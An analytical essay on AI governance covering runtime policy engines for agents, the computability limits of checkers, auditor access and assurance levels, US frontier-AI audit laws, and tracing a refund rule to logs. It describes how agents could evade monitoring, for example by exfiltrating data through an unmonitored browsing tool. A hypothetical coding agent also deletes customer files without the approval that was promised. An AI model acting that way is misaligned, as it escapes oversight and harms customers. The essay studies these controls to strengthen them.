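A company that creates an office for show still has to hire somebody to run it, and that person may take the job seriously. An AI ethics officer with no veto can still quote the company's published principles at a meeting, and a manager may find it awkward to overrule the officer in writing. Meyer and Rowan saw that public displays of commitment can lead to staff "making things work backstage". Power, whose 1997 book is a standard reference for critics of auditing, likewise concludes in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019) that accounting and auditing do not inherently undermine the value of what organisations do and may add to it.

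A company's written rules can also count against it in court. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), a woman whose husband worked for the same company sued after it refused her a promotion. The company cited its rule against employing relatives, but the court found that the promotion would not have broken the rule. The company had also often ignored the rule for male applicants whose wives worked there, and had not mentioned it to her until she complained. She won the case. In Krieger and colleagues' sample, a procedure that the judge examined and found inadequate multiplied the employee's odds of winning by almost 70. A written procedure is therefore risky for an employer that expects judges to read it closely.

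Some procedures do achieve their purpose. The research that found little benefit from diversity training also found that agreements with goals and timetables, for which the government would hold the employer accountable, increased the number of women and minorities in management. Unlike training sessions, these agreements specify a countable outcome.

### Whether evidence could refute the theory

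Sceptics can use the theory to explain almost anything a company does, and when they use it that way, the company's behaviour is not evidence for the theory. They can call a company evasive if it refuses an audit and accuse it of audit washing if it commissions one. If the company also changes its practices, they can still say that the changes don't achieve their purpose (a means–ends gap).

Meyer and Rowan proposed tests that could have counted against their theory. In one experiment, banks would consider loans to firms whose structures followed accepted models to different degrees. Meyer and Rowan asked, for instance, whether banks would lend more to a firm whose plans included econometric projections. If the projections made no difference, that would weaken the claim that such structures bring legitimacy and money. However, the experiment would not show whether the firm's conduct matched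 its plans, which is the question that matters for AI governance.

To test whether written duties change only appearances, researchers could compare companies that have a written duty with similar companies that don't, using a measure of conduct that the companies neither choose nor report. If the companies with the duty improve more, the duty has changed their conduct. Bennear's study of American factories comes close to this design, and its result counts against the sceptics, although the plants reported their own toxic releases. That result and the employment agreements that worked make it hard to argue that written duties always change only appearances.

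A narrower claim is more plausible, which is that developers depart most from their written plans where outsiders can't measure the results. This claim can also be tested. It would be false if developers followed their plans just as closely in secret internal testing as in public products that anyone can sample. Checking this would require someone who can see the internal testing, such as an auditor with deep access or a court that orders the company to produce its records.

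## The case for rules enforced while the system runs

Some people answer the sceptics by proposing that software enforce the rules instead of people. A policy–practice gap can open because the person who has to carry out a rule may be busy or under pressure. If software checks every action against the rule before it is taken, nobody has to remember the rule. Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, adds that two agents built on the same model behave differently under different rules. He therefore treats the rules as part of the system and wants them written in a form that a machine can apply.

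Kaptein and colleagues argue that some rules can only be enforced while the system runs. An agent with permission to read the customer database and to send email can leak the database. Each step is harmless alone, and removing either permission would stop legitimate work. A person can't approve every step, because a company's agents can produce more requests than anyone can read. A rule that depends on what the agent has already done therefore needs software that tracks the agent's actions as it runs.

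### How a policy engine handles one action

A language model only produces text. When an agent "makes a payment", the model writes a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as the payee and the amount, and ordinary software carries it out. A policy engine sits between the request and the tool. At a bank, it might work like this:

1. The model proposes a payment of £1,500 to a new payee.
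2. The engine reads the request, then looks up facts in the bank's own systems, such as whether the customer has passed an identity check.
3. It evaluates the bank's rules on payments.
4. It allows the payment, blocks it, or holds it until a member of staff decides.
5. It records the request, the decision and the version of the rules in force.

One of Mavračić's examples covers such an agent. Slightly simplified, it blocks any payment if the customer hasn't passed the identity check or the payee is under sanctions. It holds a payment if the risk score is 0.70 or more, or if £1,000 or more would go to a new payee. It allows other payments of up to £2,000 to existing payees. In code:

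```
decide(payment, customer):
    if not customer.identity_verified or payment.payee_sanctioned:
        return BLOCK
    if payment.risk_score >= 0.70:
        return HOLD
    if payment.new_payee and payment.amount >= 1000:
        return HOLD
    if not payment.new_payee and payment.amount <= 2000:
        return ALLOW
    return HOLD      # none of the rules above applies
```

The engine would hold the £1,500 payment at the third test. The last line is an addition to the three rules that Mavračić prints. Someone has to choose a default, because those rules don't cover a low-risk payment of £500 to a new payee or £3,000 to an existing one. The order of the rules also matters, because one payment can match several. The software for running agents described in *Agentao* (2026) puts its strictest safety checks first so that a broader permission can't override them.

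Kaptein and colleagues want the same inputs always to produce the same decision, so that an auditor can rerun it. If the engine that enforces the rules crashes, the company must either stop its agents or let them run unchecked, and the researchers think only stopping is acceptable where the law requires a guarantee. If a company uses another firm's agent and receives only its logs, the engine can detect violations afterwards but can't prevent them.

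Companies can also put the check in different places. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) lists a wrapper around each tool in the agent's code, a gateway in front of the server that provides the tools, a proxy on the network, and a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. The same policy isn't guaranteed to produce the same decision at each, though many companies use several at once and assume it will.

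### Three designs

| Design | What the rules examine | When they apply | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Cards | One proposed action and the facts around it | Before each action | Example cards that pass a format check; no measured trial in a running system |
| Governance-as-Code | Mostly the system: its data, tests, settings and logs | Before release and during use | Two company systems, compared with a manual audit |
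| Policies on Paths | The proposed action and everything the agent did before it | Before each action | A conceptual proposal without experiments |

A Policy Card is a structured file with ten required sections. Each rule lists who is acting, the action, what it acts on, the condition and the effect (allow, deny or escalate). A rule can also list the evidence to keep, such as the risk score. Exceptions to the rules expire. For example, in a card for a medical triage assistant, staff at a remote clinic can override a rule for 12 hours if two people approve. A validator rejects cards with missing sections or contradictory dates. Translating the rules into established policy languages is future work.

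Mavračić describes two ways to apply a card. A gateway can enforce it from outside, or the agent can read it and check its own actions. Kaptein and colleagues would call the second way voluntary compliance, since the agent can skip the check, and only the first way closes the policy–practice gap. The card also links its rules to clauses of the AI Act and other standards. The validator can confirm that a link exists but not that the rule satisfies the clause, so a card could itself become a form of symbolic compliance.

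Paul and Nandy propose Governance-as-Code, a framework that turns Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act into 43 pass-or-fail checks, of which 29 run before a release and 14 during use. One check compares a digital fingerprint of the retrieval index with that of the version the company last assessed. If they differ, the check fails until someone reassesses the system.

Paul and Nandy tried the checks on a financial advice chatbot and a marketing text generator. Three rebuilds of the chatbot's index over six weeks had raised its hallucination rate from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions, and the check caught the first rebuild. Across both systems, the checks found all 12 problems that a manual audit had found. Checking the chatbot took 18 hours instead of 72, and people spent 14 of the 18 reviewing failures that the software had flagged. This is decent evidence that code can do much of an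 auditor's searching, although it comes from only two systems and relies on their reading of the Act. They compared lists of findings and didn't measure whether either system behaved better afterwards.

Rules over sequences of actions are older than AI agents. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a program that may not send messages after reading a file. A monitor that enforces this rule only needs to record whether the program has read a file, and reject every message once it has.

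In Policies on Paths, Kaptein and colleagues let a rule use the agent's identity, its steps so far, the proposed step, and a ledger shared by all the company's agents. With the ledger, a bank could keep confidential deal data away from its traders even when the data would pass through two agents, each acting within its permissions. Each rule j gives a probability πⱼ that the proposed step would violate it, and the engine combines them:

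v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If ten rules each give 0.1, v is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, so the engine might block a step that no single rule would have blocked. The formula treats the rules as independent, so it overstates the risk if all ten respond to the same fact. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that rules can add up in this way. They also acknowledge that the scores in the one implementation they describe indicate how serious a concern is and are not measured probabilities. That implementation comes from Kyvvu, a company where two of the three work. *Sapien* (2026) comes closer to a working system. Its prototype generates a policy from the user's request, compiles it into a state machine like Schneider's and checks each proposed tool call against it. The generated policy can be wrong and block legitimate work.

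### Duties that are hard to code

Critics object that whoever turns the AI Act's "appropriate levels" of robustness into a number has in effect written the law. Paul and Nandy set the pass mark for resisting attacks by formula:

pass mark = the larger of (minimum for the field) and (level the provider claimed − decline it tolerates)

Suppose the minimum is 85% and the provider tolerates a decline of three percentage points from its claimed rate. A provider that claimed its system resists 95% of attacks must keep it at 92%, while one that claimed 88% needs only 85%, so a cautious claim makes the test easier. Paul and Nandy reply that their framework records every number with its source, so an assessor can contest it. This is better than an auditor using an unrecorded number, if an assessor does contest the recorded ones.

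The chatbot's owner reviewed 50 of its 12,000 daily answers. Paul and Nandy's check flagged this as far too few to detect a "5% quality deviation" with 95% confidence, but that phrase is ambiguous. If it means finding at least one bad answer on a day when 5% are bad, 59 random answers would be enough. If it means noticing that the share of bad answers has risen from 5% to 10%, the owner would need to review about 300.

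Many duties also apply to the firm rather than to its software's behavior. Governance-as-Code leaves out quality management, registration and the formal conformity procedure, and assumes that lawyers have already decided whether the system is high-risk. Kaptein and colleagues' engine can refuse to start an agent that has no named owner, but it can't detect whether the owner ever looks at the agent. An engine could similarly enforce human oversight by holding every action for approval, but Kaptein and colleagues say this would satisfy the letter of the Act while defeating its purpose.

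Coded rules work better for actions than for advice or tone. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) judged that ordinary code could enforce 74% of the security and safety requirements in three sets of tests for agents, often just by checking a tool's inputs. Such checks can miss advice. Mavračić's triage card, for example, denies the action "issue diagnosis", but if the assistant writes "this sounds like pneumonia" inside a permitted triage recommendation, the rule doesn't apply because the assistant never requested the forbidden action.

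Supporters can add software that judges the text, but it will make mistakes. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, compares a daily cap on transfers, which needs only addition, with a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. Code can check the recipient against a list, but a classifier has to decide what counts as personal information. If the company sets it to miss fewer violations, it will usually block more harmless emails. To check tone, Paul and Nandy measure eight features of a chatbot's answers, such as hedging words and reading level, and test whether they change with the user's apparent age, income, region or gender. Three of the eight did. They acknowledge that the test misses any bias these features don't capture.

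A gate also can't enforce some requirements about actions. Ray shows this for "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The gate can't recall a payment that has gone through, and blocking the payment would also stop agents that were going to confirm. The company could instead require the confirmation before the payment, which a gate can check.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

*The Two Boundaries* makes a much stronger claim, that it is mathematically impossible to govern what AI systems do by judging their behaviour. It relies on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953, which covers any property that depends only on what a program does and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

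No checker can always tell whether a program will ever email out the customer list. Any computation can be put inside a program that runs it in isolation and emails the list if it finishes. A checker that was always right about such programs would reveal whether the computation ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every computation. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a concrete case. A short program searches for an even number above two that isn't the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem in November 2026.

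*The Two Boundaries* correctly concludes that no tool can always tell from an arbitrary program's code whether it will break a policy. Companies therefore can't rely on a universal test to approve agents' code once and for all, which is a good reason to check agents while they run. The paper also concludes that no runtime monitor can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will violate a policy. That holds only if the monitor must predict the action, whereas a policy engine checks the request after the agent makes it.

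*Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) lists "This agent stays within its refund limit" among the properties that no analysis can always decide. That is true of predictions from the agent's code, but an engine can still enforce the limit while the agent runs, whatever the code would have done, as long as every refund goes through the engine. If the limit is £500 a day and the agent has already refunded £460, the engine refuses a request for another £60 because the total would be £520. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) similarly distinguishes analysis before a program runs, which can enforce only properties that an algorithm can always decide, from monitoring, which can intervene when a violation is about to happen.

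A content filter that judges one chatbot answer at a time is checking a finite piece of text, so it doesn't have to predict what a program will do. Filters make mistakes because nobody has an exact definition of "harmful", as *The Two Boundaries* also says.

The theorem also doesn't establish how often a checker will fail. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short random programs and, among those that could be classified, found 1.6% unsafe. Running each program for 128 steps exposed all the unsafe ones. Real agents aren't random programs, and someone could write a program specifically to defeat the checker, such as one that obtains the checker's verdict on itself and then does the opposite. A checker can still accept only programs it can prove safe, though it will then reject some safe ones. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) argues similarly that the limit applies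 to arbitrary AI systems and doesn't rule out building systems with guarantees from the start.

*The Two Boundaries* accepts that software can check a declared action, and proposes sending every action through one such check. Its better argument is that separate checks may not cover every action. In its example, an agent's outgoing emails pass through a filter, but the agent puts confidential data into a web address and opens it with its browsing tool, which nobody monitors. If each action independently has a 1% chance of taking an unmonitored route, the chance that at least one of 100 actions does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Most such actions would be harmless, but an agent under an attacker's influence could look for an unmonitored route.

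Computer-checked proofs show that programs in the design from *The Two Boundaries* can't act without going through the rule-enforcing engine, as long as they have no direct access to the outside world. Most existing agent software gives programs that access, so an agent that can write and run code may be able to send an email without using the monitored tool. The engine's log wouldn't show the email, because it records only requests that reach the engine. To find this gap, someone has to inspect the agent's permissions and network connections, or try to get an action past the engine.

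## The case that auditors need more power

An outsider can't inspect an agent's permissions or try to get past its policy engine unless the company agrees. People who want stronger audits see this weakness in most governance instruments. They think a log or a safety framework is useful only if someone independent of the company can use it to find out what the system does and then make the company respond. Brundage and colleagues add that publishing more documents can't replace independent scrutiny, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

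### What an auditor needs

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that its coding agent will always ask before it deletes a customer's files. But the agent deletes files without asking in one in 10,000 tasks, and more often in a version that only the company's engineers use. The developer hires an auditor to check the promise. The table shows how the audit can fail if the auditor lacks just one power.

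| Missing power | How the audit can fail |
|---|---|
| Access to the model | The auditor can only read the company's test report, which describes an older version of the agent |
| Access to records | The auditor never sees the complaints from customers who lost files |
| Access to people | Nobody mentions that engineers log these deletions as "sync errors", so a search of the logs finds nothing |
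| Data and computing resources | The auditor can afford 1,000 test runs and probably sees no deletion |
| Control over the scope | The contract excludes the internal version |
| Independence | The auditor wants next year's contract and calls the deletions a minor issue |
| The right to publish | Customers keep using the agent without knowing about the problem |
| Sanctions | Everyone can read the report, but nobody can make the developer repair the agent |

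If a deletion occurs in 1 of every 10,000 runs, the chance of seeing at least one in n test runs is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is about 10% for 1,000 runs and 95% for 30,000. Good records can partly make up for a small number of test runs, since the logs of a million real tasks would contain about 100 deletions. But deep access doesn't help if the contract excludes the worst version or if nobody has to act on the findings.

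As with HireVue's audit, a narrow scope can mislead readers even if everything in the report is true. Developers run many models and versions, including internal tools with broader permissions than the public product, so an audit of the best-known version may reveal little about the others. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". A company can also protect its public service well but leave the servers that store its model weights exposed.

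Earlier arguments concentrated on access to the model. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors with only black-box access will miss problems. An auditor who has the weights can, for example, retrain the model to see what it is capable of. They also wanted auditors to see how the developer had built and tested the model. Researchers have since tested how much such access helps. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions.

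### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report that they "found no evidence" of a danger even if one spent three weeks sending prompts and the other spent a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit report to state one of four proposed assurance levels, which grade how much confidence the audit can support given the auditor's access and methods.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
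|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents and key staff | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; staff who ignore the written rules; any deliberate concealment |
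| 2: moderate | Months | Part of the internals of key systems; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff from several departments | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Years | All models, training data and safety-related internal messages; continuous monitoring | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
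| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At level 1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. An auditor of the file-deleting agent would notice if the agent often deleted files in ordinary tests, but not if managers routinely waived the rule for internal use. Brundage and colleagues write that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did one of the first audits at this level when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of its models committing sabotage.

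At level 2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests, compares its release decisions with the written procedure, and uses statistical signatures to check that customers are getting the model the auditor examined. These checks should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results. But the auditor still has to assume that the samples are representative and that the company isn't deceiving anyone.

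To rule out deception, an auditor needs to know that the company has left nothing out. One method is compute accounting, or tracking what all of the company's chips have been used for. If the records account for only 80,000 of 100,000 chips, the other 20,000 could have trained a model that nobody mentioned. Level 4 borrows from how arms control treaties are verified, and Brundage and colleagues think it may one day be needed to check an agreement between the United States and China. Inspectors would take some chips apart to look for tampering, and employees could earn a bounty for reporting hidden computing power.

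In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought level 3 was very difficult and level 4 was not yet feasible. They estimated that level 1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 several million dollars a year, but called these figures highly uncertain. Large developers can easily afford level 2, so money is probably not the main obstacle. The main obstacle might be a shortage of auditors, since the specialised organisations probably had only a few hundred people working on frontier AI at the end of 2025.

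The levels are ordered reasonably, but they rest on expert judgment and comparisons with other industries. Nobody has shown how many more faults a level 2 audit finds than a level 1 audit. Several authors also work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

An assurance level describes only how confident the auditor is, so even an audit at a high level can miss a means–ends gap if it only checks whether a company follows a weak safety framework. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing regulations contain few substantive standards and mostly require companies to have some kind of safety policy.

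### Illinois, the White House Accord and the FRONTIER Act

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The revenue threshold, dates and fines in the table below come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A fact sheet from the software distributor Carahsoft describes what companies must publish.

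The White House Accord is a voluntary agreement that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. It originally had no deadlines, but Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to some. By 31 December 2026, each company must hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, so a company may hire its auditor a month before there are standards to audit against. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

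The FRONTIER Act is a bill pending in the U.S. House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). OpenAI has endorsed it (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The details here come from the bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) and a summary by Rep. Lori Trahan's office (*Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

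| | Illinois SB 315 | White House Accord | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an auditor | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| Starting date | 1 January 2028 | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | A year after the bill becomes law |
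| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| What the auditor checks | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | Whether the developer's safety controls work | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework |
| What the developer must publish | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days | The deadlines don't include publishing any findings | A redacted report |
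| Penalties | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | None | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

In Illinois, a developer that skipped its first audit would risk a fine about as large as the estimated price of a level 2 audit. Under the FRONTIER Act, a violation that lasted 30 days could cost up to $30 million.

The bill would also create a second, more powerful kind of examiner, the independent verification organisation. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one licensed by the Commerce Department. The annual auditor checks whether a developer follows its framework, which can reveal a policy–practice gap. The verifier would also judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough, which can reveal a means–ends gap.

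A verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. Violating such an order could cost up to $10 million a day. Sanctions are the power from the file-deleting agent example that evaluators most clearly lack today, and the bill would provide them for the worst cases.

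The bill would also give verifiers a reason to report faults. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had assessed turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate repair, which the developer then failed to make.

However, under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, and two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, objects that the bill doesn't provide for records made at the time of events or for truly independent verification, so oversight would begin too late.

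If the bill passes, the Illinois audits may never begin, because it would stop states from imposing their own requirements on third-party audits of catastrophic risk. The official summary lists the Illinois law among the statutes the bill targets.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and one might even hire the firm that helped design its controls. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance services and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. The complaint is still fair, because a company could meet the December deadline by hiring almost anybody.

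Some states have begun to fill this gap. According to the Transparency Coalition, one new California law creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering audits. Another asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors.

Qualified auditors may still go easy on a client that pays them. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both forbid an auditor from having a financial interest in the developer, such as shares, but the FRONTIER Act expressly allows the developer to pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues say the fee should never depend on the audit's result. They add that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still hope for another contract or for access to the next model.

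Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. Frontier AI has so few companies that auditors would find it hard to stay under these limits. An auditor paid equally by all six signatories of the Accord, and by nobody else, would get about 17% of its fees from each.

Insurers could pay instead, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Other options are a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. Brundage and colleagues want research on these before they recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well they work. Their level 3 already requires someone other than the audited company to pay. The annual audit in the FRONTIER Act would fall short of that level if the developer paid for it, even if the auditor could see everything.

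Giving auditors more access can weaken their independence. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports two objections. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, expects such evaluators to befriend the staff and find it hard to criticise them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

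Yet Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, because even a million documents are useless if nobody explains them. An auditor who follows this advice will have to spend a lot of time with the developer's staff. One safeguard is to have somebody check the auditors. At level 3, several firms would share the work, and an oversight body would read the full reports and could inspect the audit itself. Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods for people who move between a developer and its auditor.

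### Secrecy and publication

Developers have good reasons to limit what auditors see. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without its safeguards. Privacy law restricts access to some training data, and export controls may prevent foreign auditors from seeing some technical information. An auditor with several clients could reveal one developer's trade secrets to another.

Companies considering a merger have a similar problem and use "clean teams", whose members may read the other firm's confidential files but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest adapting clean teams for AI audits. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices or on monitored computers, and the developer could divide the most sensitive material among auditors.

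Auditors have secrets to protect too, because a developer that saw the test questions could train its model to answer them. A secure enclave, a protected area inside a chip, can let the auditor test a model without being able to copy it, while hiding the questions from the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in production.

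The dispute over publication is harder to settle with technology. Many evaluators now work under confidential contracts, and some developers don't name the evaluators they used. Amodei said the evaluators at Anthropic would have the right to publish their findings. The company could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo replied that a company which reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial rather than technical.

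Chiodo's objection goes too far if it means that auditors should publish everything, since a full report on a model's ability to help make a biological weapon could help someone make one. Edwards's point is harder to answer, because the developer of the file-deleting agent could call the agent's failure rate proprietary, and readers couldn't tell whether the developer was protecting a trade secret or hiding an embarrassing figure.

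Someone who has read both the redacted and unredacted versions of a safety document could judge whether the redactions are reasonable. METR saw one such document unredacted and was able to comment publicly on its redactions. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it was fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to justify their redactions and let the Commerce Department set standards for those justifications.

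## How to follow one requirement from the document to the user

Even an auditor with full access has to turn a written rule into something they can check against records. The following example and its figures are invented. An online shop uses an AI agent to answer customers, and the shop's policy contains the clause "The support agent may not refund more than $200 without human approval." Traceability means being able to follow that clause through its control, test, log record, effect on customers and later changes.

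Aviation engineers have had to trace requirements for decades. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. Where a software failure could cause a catastrophic accident, developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Code that can't be traced to a requirement counts against the developer in certification, even if it works. NASA's *SWE-052* requires links from software requirements to hazards, design, tests and known faults. NASA lets small projects keep these links in a spreadsheet, but somebody has to update it by hand.

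The method doesn't fully carry over to AI, because nobody can identify the weights that make a model ask for approval. Zietsman therefore proposes applying it to the documents that govern an AI system. The shop can also trace the clause without looking inside the model, by linking it to ordinary software, tests and payment records. Those links won't explain why the model proposed a particular refund, but the clause doesn't require an explanation.

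### Turning the clause into testable statements

The clause leaves a lot open, including whether approval for one refund covers another and whether the approver has to read anything. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) breaks each rule into much the same parts as a Policy Card, including the actor, the condition and the decision, and adds the person responsible. One of its examples, a purchasing agent that needs human approval above €5,000, is close to the shop's case.

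The shop arrives at four statements:

1. If a request is for more than $200, no money leaves until a person has approved it.
2. The approval names the customer, the order and the amount.
3. The approver looked at the case before approving it.
4. Customers who are owed more than $200 get it about as reliably as customers who are owed slightly less.

The shop adds the statement about customers who are owed money, which isn't in the clause, because an agent could follow the clause by refusing every large refund.

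Each statement needs an observable, which is something in the records that would differ if the statement were false. For prior approval, the observable is the time of the approval compared with the time of the payment. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that before anyone looks at the data, a company should also specify the version of the rule, the period, the records, who writes them and how to reach a verdict. Otherwise, it could pick whichever month or log looked best.

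Zhao works through a firm's claim that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The firm's policy requires each approval to be made on a separate server that issues permissions. One email has a confirmation in the agent's own chat window but no record of an approval on that server, so it contradicts the claim. Supporting the claim takes much more evidence, because the firm has to show that its records cover every email. If it has lost the server's log for an hour, nobody can tell whether an email sent in that hour complied.

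### Assigning a control and testing it

Koch recommends enforcing a rule while the system runs if software can detect the action before it happens, the rule is precise, and correcting the action afterwards would be too late. The $200 limit meets these conditions. The shop puts a policy engine in front of the payment tool. The engine holds any payment above $200 until a staff member approves it, then checks that the approval matches the payment. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), major agent platforms have converged on pauses of this kind, in which the agent resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. Software can't detect whether the approver paid attention, so the shop has to measure that separately.

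Before release, engineers give the agent 300 simulated refund requests for more than $200, and it pays none of them without approval. An agent that failed in 1% of such cases would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests, so at 95% confidence the true failure rate could be as high as 1%. With 600 large requests a month, a 1% failure rate would mean about six unapproved refunds a month. To lower this upper limit to 0.1%, the engineers would need about 3,000 tests with no failures.

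This calculation assumes that the simulated requests resemble real ones. The engineers should also test awkward cases, such as a refund of exactly $200, an approval for a different order, or a crash of the policy engine. The crash is worth testing because the default settings may let actions through. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) examines a governance system called Oathpost, which by default allows an agent's action and raises an alert if it can't get a decision.

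An awkward case can be left out of the requirement and the tests even when people know about it. Dr. Dobb's reports that engineers on the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe lost in 1999, knew that its touchdown sensors would give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. The software was supposed to ignore that signal, but the written requirement didn't describe it and the designers didn't properly account for it, so the engines probably shut down 40 metres above the surface. At the shop, the finance staff know that refunds sometimes go out in two parts, but nobody has included this in the requirement or the tests.

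### Recording each decision

Suppose a customer asks for a $450 refund. A log entry that reads "refund approved" could mean that a person agreed, that the engine sent the payment tool a command to pay, that the tool made the payment, or that the customer received the money. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes an experimental format for evidence about individual AI decisions. The format has a separate record for each of these events: Decision, Control, Execution and Effect.

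The Control record contains a digital fingerprint of the action someone authorised, and the Execution record contains one of the action the software carried out. If a staff member approved a payment of $250 and the tool paid $450, the fingerprints differ. If the Execution record is missing, a checking program reports it as missing and doesn't treat the payment as made.

Abak also grades how well a record is protected, though no grade establishes that the record is true. At the lowest grade, a checker can confirm only that the record is well formed and matches its own fingerprint. At the next, the checker can also confirm who signed it. At the highest, an independent witness has vouched for the latest entry in the log.

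AIREP doesn't require a full copy of the policy as it stood at the time, so the shop should store the version of its rule with each decision. Otherwise it may not be able to tell later whether the limit that day was $200. The format is also immature. One outside programmer has written software that produces records in an early version, and another has written software that checks records in the current one, but no two outsiders have shown that their programs work together on the same version.

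### What a tamper-evident log proves

Most tamper-evident logs use a hash chain. Software computes a short fingerprint for each entry from the entry itself and the previous entry's fingerprint. If somebody later changes $450 to $150 in an entry, that entry no longer matches its fingerprint. Whoever controls the log could recompute the whole chain, so an outsider should keep a copy of a recent fingerprint. If the chain still matches that copy, nobody has altered the entries that fingerprint covers since the outsider received it.

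An intact chain doesn't prove that the log is complete. Shaw crashed Oathpost's database while it was set to confirm decisions before saving them to disk. Seven decisions disappeared over five runs, and every chain still passed its check, because losing the newest entries shortens a chain without breaking it. Shaw then tested the normal setting, in which the system saves each decision before it answers. In 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, no decision that a client had received was missing.

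The safer setting limits speed. On Shaw's laptop, one customer organisation could typically get about 58 decisions a second, far more than a shop that pays one refund every four minutes needs. However, some recorded decisions reached the client late or not at all, so an entry marked "allowed" doesn't prove that the refund happened.

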